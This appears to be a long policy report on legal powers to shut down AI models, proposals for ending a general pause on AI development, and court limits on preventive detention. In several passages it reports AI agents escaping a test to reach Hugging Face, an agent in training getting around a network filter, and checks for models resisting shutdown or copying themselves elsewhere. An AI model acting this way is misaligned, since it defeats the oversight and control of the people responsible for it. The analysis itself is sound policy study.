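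Suppose the bill has become law and, at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the Secretary orders a company to shut down its model. The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating data, notify users where it can and confirm that it has obeyed. It has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. If the company files its request at the last moment, the Secretary must decide by Monday 8 March. The request counts as refused if the Secretary has not answered by then.

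The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order, in this case by 30 April. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. If the company keeps the model running, the Secretary can fine it up to $20 million a day, after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the maximum rate, 25 days of fines would total $500 million, which is also the bill's annual revenue threshold for covering a company.

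The bill sets out no further steps after 30 April. If the company verifies a repair in mid-May, it has no procedure for requesting an end to the order, and the Secretary has no set date for re-examining the order. The Secretary must send Congress a report on the incident and the actions ordered, but need not update the report. The Secretary can still lift the order voluntarily, as Commerce did in June, but the company has no right to insist on it.

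The 48-hour window is a poor substitute for a later review. In that time, a company can point out that officials have identified the wrong system or misread the facts, but it may not yet know what caused the incident. According to Perez, OpenAI took four days to trace the July break-in to its own agents. Designing and testing a repair would normally take longer.

### A trigger in the past

The missing end date matters more because the order depends on the Secretary determining that an incident has occurred. Repairing the system does not change whether the incident occurred, so the legal basis for the order would remain even if the company fixed the system completely.

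The company's one remaining argument is that a shutdown that was proportionate in March might be excessive by May, since the bill requires the action to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A court could accept this. But the text ties proportionality to the original incident rather than the remaining danger, and the company's deadline for going to court may have passed before the argument becomes strong.

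The same trigger can also delay officials too long. The definition excludes anything that happens in red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, or in other structured testing. If a laboratory's tests showed that a widely used model could disable a power grid, the Secretary would still have to wait until the model did something on the list.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would have covered the July break-in, because the break-in began in a test. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment by the time they reached Hugging Face. That reading seems fair, but the government would still have to show that the bill covers an unreleased model, even though it was written for systems that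 companies offer to others.

The bill would probably not have covered the June case either, because nobody had reported that Fable itself resisted a shutdown or caused damage on the scale the bill requires.

### The sponsors' case and Thierer's objection

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. They argue in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) that no current rule requires developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. They add that Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June. The announcement cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, contends that reliable controls would help American companies because developers who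 can stop their agents will release them faster and win customers in riskier markets.

Perez's research supports the sponsors' view that a technical capability is needed. He analysed 1,213 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible in principle but absent, legal authority was usually missing, although in cases involving agents or physical harm it was usually the technology. These results call for some caution because two language models did the initial classification and only about a tenth of the incidents involved agents. They still suggest that a legal power to halt an agent would often be useless unless its developer had already built a way to do so.

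The case for the order power is weaker, and supporters have described it as broader than it is. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But an order requires an incident, and the bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the part on which technical measures the Secretary should consider requiring companies to have ready.

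Adam Thierer's main objection is that officials are more likely to misuse the power than to stop an intrusion with it. This objection is stronger because the orders are open-ended. An official who wanted to pressure a company would need only one qualifying incident, and could then decline to lift the order even if the danger had passed. The Secretary also has a wide range of actions available, including suspending any account or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law, or merely the company's terms of service.

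But this objection applies mostly to how the bill limits the power to issue orders. It applies less to the duty to maintain a shutdown capability, which a company could use on its own initiative. An end date and a trigger based on present danger would not stop a dishonest official from issuing a bad order, but they would make it harder to keep the order in force.

### The bill's prospects and the FRONTIER Act

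The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. He gained influence on 18 November, when House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post in the House. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. But Trump threatened before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). If the bill does not pass by 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could then add an end date.

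Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could act before a death or a loss of control. Because the power covers development, it is also better suited than H.R. 9917 to a danger that appears before a company releases its model.

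As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, described a version that would keep state laws that offer more protection and override weaker ones. A week later she had not published the bill text. Whether stronger state laws survive matters for California, where the governor now wants the state to have its own shutdown power.

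### California's duty to rescind

Newsom revived the shutdown idea in September 2026, two years after his veto. His executive order directed agencies to draft new safety rules, including a kill switch (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). He also asked a group of experts to explore how companies and the state could make sure that someone can shut down a dangerous model (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The four advisers included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI.

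The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an account by Anadolu Agency, reports that officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would remain in force pending judicial review, but the developer could ask the court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

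This would correct the worst fault in H.R. 9917, because California's officials would need a present danger to justify the order and would have to lift it when the danger ended. The least-restrictive rule is also stronger than a general requirement of proportionality, because officials could not shut down the whole model if blocking tool use would remove the threat.

The "imminent danger" wording still needs careful drafting. A model that nobody is running poses no imminent danger, so officials who read the words literally would have to rescind every successful shutdown almost immediately. Korea's emergency power has the same problem. Legislators presumably want officials to ask whether the danger would return if the model were restarted unchanged. This question is better but harder to answer, and a cautious official could keep answering yes for years.

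The state would normally act only after the company had failed to. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that it would also apply when a company is unable to act, and that the report treats a full shutdown as a last resort. Companies would prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, covering training, agents and user access. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. According to the report, models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable.

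These recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Al Bayan reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra intends to work with them to turn the recommendations into law.

A proposed California ballot initiative would create a commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*. In limited circumstances, the commission could also delay a company's planned expansion of AI capabilities, subject to timelines written into the measure. Such a delay is closer to a waiting period than to an emergency halt, so it is easier to write a fixed timetable for it.

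Britain had no binding AI statute in July 2026, but a proposed amendment there deals with shutting down the data centres where models run. Perez found no legal instrument in force that covers the servers, processors or power supply. A data centre usually serves many customers, so closing one could cut off businesses unconnected to the dangerous system. A power to close data centres would therefore need a tighter time limit than an order against a single model.

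### The rules compared

| Rule or proposal | What allows a halt | Time limit on the halt | Review after it starts | What ends it | Status, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A risky system in breach of the Act, if the operator does not correct it | None | One check by other authorities and the Commission | A finding that the measure was unjustified; no restart test | Enacted |
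| EU AI Act, Article 82 | A high-risk system that complies but is still dangerous | None | The Commission decides whether the measure was justified | Removal of the risk; no stated test | Enacted |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A Commission request to a model provider | None | None scheduled | Not specified | Enacted |
| Korea, Intelligent Informatization Act | Imminent harm to life or body | None | None scheduled | Not specified | In force |
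| Korea, AI Act | A breach of safety duties | None | None scheduled | Correction of the breach | In force |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | A serious incident | "Temporary"; no maximum | None scheduled | Not specified | In force |
| China, 2026 measures | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | None | None scheduled | Not specified | In force |
| US, H.R. 9917 | A past covered incident | None | Only if the company petitions | Not specified | In House committee |
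| California recommendations | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of loss of control | None reported | Judicial review | The end of the imminent danger | Not law; legislature returns 7 December |

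## What would end a general pause on AI development?

No government has yet imposed a general pause on AI development. A developer could not end such a pause by repairing its own model, so something else would have to end it. Campaigners and researchers have proposed fixed terms, conditions such as scientific consensus, and treaties whose members decide when to relax the limits. Most of their proposals describe what should stop in far more detail than what would allow it to resume. OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own work in 2026, and each company decides for itself when to resume.

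### From six months to twenty years

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on "giant AI experiments", by which it meant systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). The companies did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". When the six months ended, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) collected signatories' views on what should happen next. Because the letter set only a minimum length, it is unclear what would have ended the pause if the companies had agreed to it.

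*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, covers a much longer period. If governments carried out its first phase correctly, nobody should be able to develop superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) for 20 years. A second phase would create international institutions to keep those controls in place, and a third would develop the science needed to build powerful AI under human control. The 20 years looks more like an estimate of how long the controls would hold than an expiry date.

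Other proposals would slow development without stopping it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen published a plan in July 2026 that would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a shorter delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make models safer. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" shares his aim, but that phrase doesn't specify how slow development would need to be.

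Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. But he did not define a critical level of capability, and no calendar date marks the end of an "extra" year, because nobody can observe how long development would otherwise have taken.

His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, makes a more definite proposal. Congress would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, so that people stay involved as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially, and Amodei gave no maximum. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company,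 objects that Amodei never discusses how to align the officials in charge of AI, though he writes at length about aligning AI itself. The objection is reasonable when officials can extend a delay without limit, but a statutory maximum would answer much of it.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model. In his group's forecasting model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of about three and a half to five months, though the distributions were very wide. These estimates suggest that the wait would fall well short of Amodei's extra year or two unless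 the agency lengthened it.

### Consensus and public support

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets no time limit. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that is "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The full text, in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, is one sentence long and does not specify who counts as a scientist, how broad the consensus must be, or which public must agree.

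These gaps would matter a great deal in practice. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% thought there was at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. It would be odd to call this a scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe, even though most respondents did not put the chance that high.

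Suppose governments appointed a council of 20 experts and required 18 votes to lift the ban. Three members who were never satisfied could keep it in place indefinitely. If 11 votes were enough, the ban could end while nine experts still expected a catastrophe.

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that governments might not accept an expert council's answer even if the experts agreed. A government might worry more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or be more or less cautious than the council about both. Finke considers giving the council narrower questions, such as whether anyone has built a capable system that testers cannot trick into producing harmful output. In about 3,000 hours of testing, no tester tricked one research group's system on all ten test cases, but several people did so within five days when the challenge was opened to everyone.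 A condition of this kind would need to specify who tests the system and for how long, or a developer could pass by choosing weak testers.

Finke finds it plausible that people in the United States and Britain would back limits on AI, but data for most countries are sparse. The Statement's supporters would also have to decide whether majority support in the country that builds the system is enough to end the pause when the danger extends to everyone.

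### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit. Members would also ban research aimed at more capable general AI, but people could keep using existing models.

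The treaty would have unlimited duration, and a member could withdraw on 12 months' notice. The drafters suggest that restrictions might end once several things are in place:

- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) with years of success behind it
- a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
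- a cautious AI project under global monitoring

They add that world leaders may want further conditions, such as on unemployment or concentrated power, and that the details are open to debate. These conditions are more detailed than the Statement's, but whether they are met still depends mostly on what counts as "strong" and "consensus".

Under the draft, a technical body could test the models that members are allowed to train and use the results to decide whether the thresholds need revising. This review could tighten the limits as easily as relax them, but it isn't a scheduled decision on whether to continue the halt. The draft is more specific about ending an attack than about ending the pause. A state that sabotages or bombs a forbidden AI project must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and must stop when they are met.

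Scher and colleagues argue that a long halt is justified because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They acknowledge that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough. If leaders plan for a pause lasting decades and alignment turns out to be easy, they can end it early. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research instead describes a short pause as a way to allow time to set up a stable, long-term moratorium.

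### A deadline for writing the conditions

Finke looked at eight comparable international agreements, on subjects from nuclear arms to the ozone layer, and found that none had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover a state that wants to leave before then. A drafter of an AI treaty therefore has many withdrawal clauses to copy but almost no examples of conditions for lifting a pause.

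Finke's own proposal is a five-year agreement to cap the computing power used in training. During that time, a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would have to accept these conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and left binding limits for later. Finke would impose the limits at once and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later, because AI moves much faster than ozone loss.

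A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might leave members bound while an outsider overtook them. That reasoning makes MIRI's 12-month notice period harder to defend. But MIRI's proposal would also track chips worldwide and block exports to outsiders, and if those controls worked, members would have less need to leave quickly.

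### The companies' own pauses in 2026

A voluntary pause is easier to begin and to end than a treaty. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. A rival's progress can therefore be a reason for Anthropic to continue development even without adequate safeguards.

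Both companies nevertheless paused some work after the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI described its August halts in *Path to Astra*, and the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India covered the September halt. Anthropic described its summer measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In the table, reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.

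| Company and date | What stopped | How long, or until what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning of its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments; it also halted outside hacking tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
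| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January; longer if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |

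OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. OpenAI gave a condition for restarting but no date, and it is unclear whether the pause has ended.

According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's November delay was meant to allow time to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and did not follow any security incident. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened, since outsiders never saw the original November start date and won't see the new one. The article accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market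 prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic sets the criteria, judges whether it has met them and announces the result.

The size of the sacrifice is also disputed. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group calculates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this calculation slightly underestimates the effect. Both could be right, because a company can lose much of its lead over a rival without changing when the industry as a whole builds something dangerous.

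Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day version of the wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), a critic who wants development to stop altogether assumes six more generations of Claude before the most dangerous stage, which would bring the total wait to 12 weeks. Lifland is more favorable, calling the commitment "non-negligible" and estimating that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

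### Would developers just wait out a fixed term?

Finke's main objection to a fixed term is that developers who expect the pause to lapse will spend it preparing. They could build data centres and refine their training methods, then begin a far larger training run the day after the pause ends. With a fixed end date, everyone with a stake in the outcome would also know when to lobby governments.

The preparation could have a large effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued through a five-year cap on the size of training runs, a run at the cap would by the end achieve what had required 243 (3⁵) times as much computation at the start. Progress might well be slower, since researchers need large experiments to find better methods and the cap would forbid some of them.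 Even so, the pause would have stopped much less progress than it appeared to, and lifting the cap would let developers use the better methods in bigger runs.

MIRI would ban the research as well. Developers would then have less progress to exploit when the pause ended, but this is a serious drawback, and MIRI itself calls restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. Finke would raise the cap in steps, which seems a better reply for anyone who accepts a limited term. Developers would gain less from being ready on a particular day, and governments could stop at any step that went badly. Amodei's argument suggests another reply, which is that safety researchers also get the extra time. He thinks they can learn far more from today's models than they could from those of 2023. If safety work advances faster than preparations for the next large training run, a pause can be worthwhile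 even if developers merely wait it out.

Arms control gives some support to the worry about end dates. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two countries used the extension, but Russia suspended its participation before it ended, and the treaty has now expired. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons shows that an end date need not be final. It had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

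### Would an open condition become a permanent ban?

If the condition for ending a pause can never be met, the pause amounts to a ban. Experts may never agree. Someone who wants the pause to continue may also work to keep the condition unmet. Finke notes that if the test were an absence of harmful AI incidents, such a person could cause some. If the test were a joint global project that had to include a particular country, that country could delay the end of the pause indefinitely.

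A pause could also keep researchers from getting the evidence needed to end it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The same objection could apply to MIRI's treaty, which would forbid training stronger systems until researchers had shown they could align them. Researchers might need stronger systems to show this. Amodei's view of today's models weakens the objection, since he calls them "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. Alignment researchers would have plenty to do during a pause, but it's uncertain whether success on today's models would convince anyone that superintelligence could be aligned.

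A long pause would also do harm. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, many people would die during a pause of decades who could otherwise have been saved. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* acknowledges that delay would harm people now alive, but still makes a strong case for "building the brakes", meaning gaining the ability to restrain development if the evidence for doing so gets stronger. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* goes further than Amodei and calls the Statement's prohibition itself potentially dangerous.

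Defenders of an open condition can point out that no treaty binds a state forever. Under MIRI's draft, any member can leave after a year's notice, and leaders can lift the restrictions sooner if they decide a shorter halt is acceptable. But withdrawal is a poor way to end a pause, because a state is likely to leave out of fear that a rival is cheating or catching up, and neither would make superintelligence safer.

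The better reply is that ending a pause too early could be a worse mistake than ending it too late. If governments keep a pause for too long, they can still end it the following year, although the people who died waiting are a real loss. If they end it too early and MIRI is right about extinction, they get no second attempt. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which experts dispute. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten has reason to accept a much longer pause than someone who puts it at one in a million.

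Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz asks him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. The question is useful because it separates the worry about China from the worry about permanence. If Amodei objects only because of China, a treaty that China had signed and others could verify would resolve his objection. If he thinks the benefits of AI are too great to postpone even then, no condition for ending a pause is likely to satisfy him.

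The worry about China limits what one country can do alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Amodei thinks the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so his extra year or two would have to come partly from slowing China, through the export controls and negotiations he also supports. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Under his plan, a national pause could therefore end because diplomacy had failed, even though the danger had not changed.

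Much of the disagreement is about what happens when the parties cannot agree. Under MIRI's draft, the pause continues, so a member that prefers the restrictions can refuse every proposed condition. Under Finke's, it can end after five years, or seven with the extension, so a member that wants to resume has little reason to accept any condition. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions without requiring every member to agree. That would make it harder for a single member to block a decision, but the United States and China would probably both insist on belonging to the group, and either could still block a decision if the group had to be unanimous.

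## What limits does the law put on detaining dangerous people?

States confine some people until a condition is met, so judges have long had to decide what happens when nobody can meet it. Preventive detention means locking people up for what they may do, rather than as punishment for what they have done. It includes compulsory commitment to a psychiatric hospital, holding some defendants before trial because they might attack someone, and holding some offenders after their sentences have ended.

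Courts in the United States and Europe have limited the power to detain dangerous people, but they have rarely set a maximum number of days. Several have upheld indefinite detention.

### A length that fits the purpose

In May 1968 Indiana charged Theon Jackson, aged 27, with stealing a total of nine dollars in two robberies. Jackson was deaf, could not read or write, and had the mental level of a pre-school child. Two doctors doubted that he would ever understand the charges, and an interpreter testified that the state had no facility that could teach him to communicate. But the judge committed him until the mental health department certified that he was "sane". Indiana's statute did not require anyone to re-examine him.

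In *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the length of a confinement must bear a reasonable relation to its purpose. Indiana was confining Jackson to make him fit for trial, so it could hold him only as long as it reasonably needed to find out whether he would probably become fit in the foreseeable future. If he would not, the state had to release him or start ordinary commitment proceedings, in which it would have to show that he needed care or detention. Even if he was likely to become fit, the state could keep holding him only if he was making progress.

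Indiana had argued that the order was temporary because Jackson's condition might change. The Court concluded from the evidence that the commitment was permanent in practice. It declined to set a time limit because facilities differed between states, but noted that Jackson had already been confined for three and a half years. New York had recently limited the confinement of defendants like him to 90 days for misdemeanor charges and two-thirds of the maximum prison sentence for felony charges.

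Later the same month, the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case of Edward McNeil, whom a Maryland judge had sent to an institution for observation without first hearing his side. McNeil, who was serving a five-year sentence, refused to cooperate with the psychiatrists. Six years later, his sentence had expired but he was still being held for observation. Maryland argued that observation alone did not require a full hearing. The Court replied that this argument might have had some force if the observation had been brief. *McNeil v. Director, Patuxent Institution* (1972) allows lesser safeguards for a short confinement, but only if the state strictly limits its duration.

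McNeil's case bears directly on emergency orders against AI systems. A regulator may have good reason to act within hours and hear the company afterwards, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. That reason gets weaker every week, and an order issued without a hearing because it was urgent should not still be in force months later without one.

### When the ground disappears

Terry Foucha drove a married couple out of their home with a revolver and then fired at police officers. In 1984 a Louisiana court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and committed him to a psychiatric facility. Four years later the staff recommended his release, having seen no sign of mental illness since he arrived. One of the doctors appointed by the court thought he had probably suffered from a drug-induced psychosis and had recovered. But Foucha had an antisocial personality, which the doctor did not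 regard as a mental disease, and he had been in several fights. The doctor testified that he would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that Foucha was harmless. Louisiana law required Foucha to prove that he was not dangerous, so the judge sent him back to the facility.

In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Terry Foucha, whom the state had confined as both mentally ill and dangerous. The majority held that the state could hold him on that basis only while both remained true. To hold him for his antisocial personality instead, the state had to establish that ground in proper proceedings. The majority also objected that Louisiana "need prove nothing" to keep him, since state law required the detainee to prove he was not dangerous.

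Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote the majority needed, took a narrower view. She thought a state might be able to confine someone like Foucha after his recovery if it matched the length and conditions of confinement to the danger he still posed. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, thought the majority had wrongly applied the rules for civil patients to a man who had committed a violent crime. The decision therefore bars a state from holding a recovered patient on the ground that he can't prove he is safe, but it leaves room for a more narrowly tailored law.

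The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar rule in *Case of Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979). Frits Winterwerp's local mayor had committed him to a psychiatric hospital in 1968 under an emergency procedure. Six weeks later, a court confirmed the confinement at his wife's request. Another court then renewed it year after year, based on reports from the doctor treating him.

The Dutch system set many deadlines. An emergency order lasted three weeks unless the public prosecutor changed the term, a provisional order lasted six months, and a full order lasted up to a year. The doctor had to record his findings daily for the first two weeks, weekly for the next six months and monthly after that. Yet no judge heard Winterwerp, nobody notified him of the orders, and he had no chance to challenge the medical reports. He insisted he was not ill and asked for release four times, according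 to the Council of Europe's *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands*.

In Winterwerp v. the Netherlands, the European Court of Human Rights set three conditions for detaining someone on grounds of mental disorder. Objective medical evidence must show a true disorder, except in an emergency; the disorder must be serious enough to warrant confinement; and the confinement remains valid only while the disorder persists. Winterwerp's detention met these conditions, but the court still found that the Netherlands had violated his right to have a court review it. His detention order expired every year, but this gave him very little protection because the people who wanted him confined supplied all the evidence for renewal.

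The persistence rule can also work against detainees, by keeping them confined after parliament has narrowed the power used to detain them. Belgium passed a law that reserved compulsory confinement for people who had committed the most serious offences. Two men confined for lesser offences under the old law then asked to be discharged. In *Case of Denis and Irvine v. Belgium* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the refusal to release them, because their disorders persisted and the Belgian judges did not have to weigh how serious their offences were.

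### How much the state must prove

American civil courts normally decide for the side whose case is more probable, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court had to choose a standard of proof for indefinitely committing Frank Addington, a mentally ill man who had threatened his parents and damaged their home. Addington admitted that he was ill but denied that he was probably dangerous.

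The Court described a standard of proof as a way of dividing the risk of error between the two sides. In a dispute about money, the ordinary civil standard divides that risk about equally. The Court rejected that standard for indefinite confinement because a person should not have to bear an equal share of the risk when a mistake would hurt him far more than it would hurt the state.

The justices also rejected the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Unlike a criminal jury, which decides whether someone committed a particular act, a psychiatrist has to interpret a patient's condition and predict his behaviour. The Court doubted that a state could ever prove such a prediction to the criminal standard. (Such predictions are also not very accurate, which is a separate problem.) It settled on an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence. One reason it gave was that doctors,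 relatives and friends would keep watching the patient and could correct a mistaken commitment later. The law review article *Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt, and should have left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and legislators.

The U.S. Supreme Court has accepted less proof in some cases. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), it allowed the indefinite commitment of a man acquitted by reason of insanity, although he had shown his insanity only by a preponderance of the evidence. The Court reasoned that a proven criminal act is evidence of danger, and that a hearing within 50 days gave him a prompt chance to show he had recovered. He could be held even though he had already spent longer in hospital than he could have spent in prison. Under the same reasoning, an actual break-in by an AI system could justify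 the first weeks of an order to pause or contain it, provided that a real hearing followed.

*Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) is the strongest American authority for long preventive detention. Kansas had passed a law to confine people who were likely to commit sexual violence because of a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder. It used the law against Leroy Hendricks, who had a long record of abusing children and was about to leave prison. The Court upheld the commitment by five votes to four. It was willing to tolerate confinement that could last for the rest of his life when each court proceeding could authorise at most one year, and Kansas had to prove its case again beyond reasonable doubt to keep him longer. *Addington* had required a lower standard of proof.

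### Six months, in immigration cases

The best-known time limit on detention comes from the immigration case of Kestutis Zadvydas. He was born in a German camp for displaced people, had lived in the United States since he was eight, and had a long criminal record. Officials normally have 90 days to deport someone after a final order, but a federal statute says they "may" detain certain people for longer. Germany and Lithuania both refused to take Zadvydas, and the government claimed it could detain him for as long as it chose.

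The U.S. Supreme Court's *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001) interpreted the statute to allow detention only for the time reasonably necessary to deport someone. Courts presume that the first six months of detention are reasonable. After that, if the detainee gives good reason to think that deportation is not significantly likely in the reasonably foreseeable future, the government must rebut this with evidence or release him under supervision. The longer he has been detained, the sooner his deportation must be expected. For example, a consulate's promise to issue travel papers within the year might justify detaining someone for a seventh month, but probably not for a fourth year.

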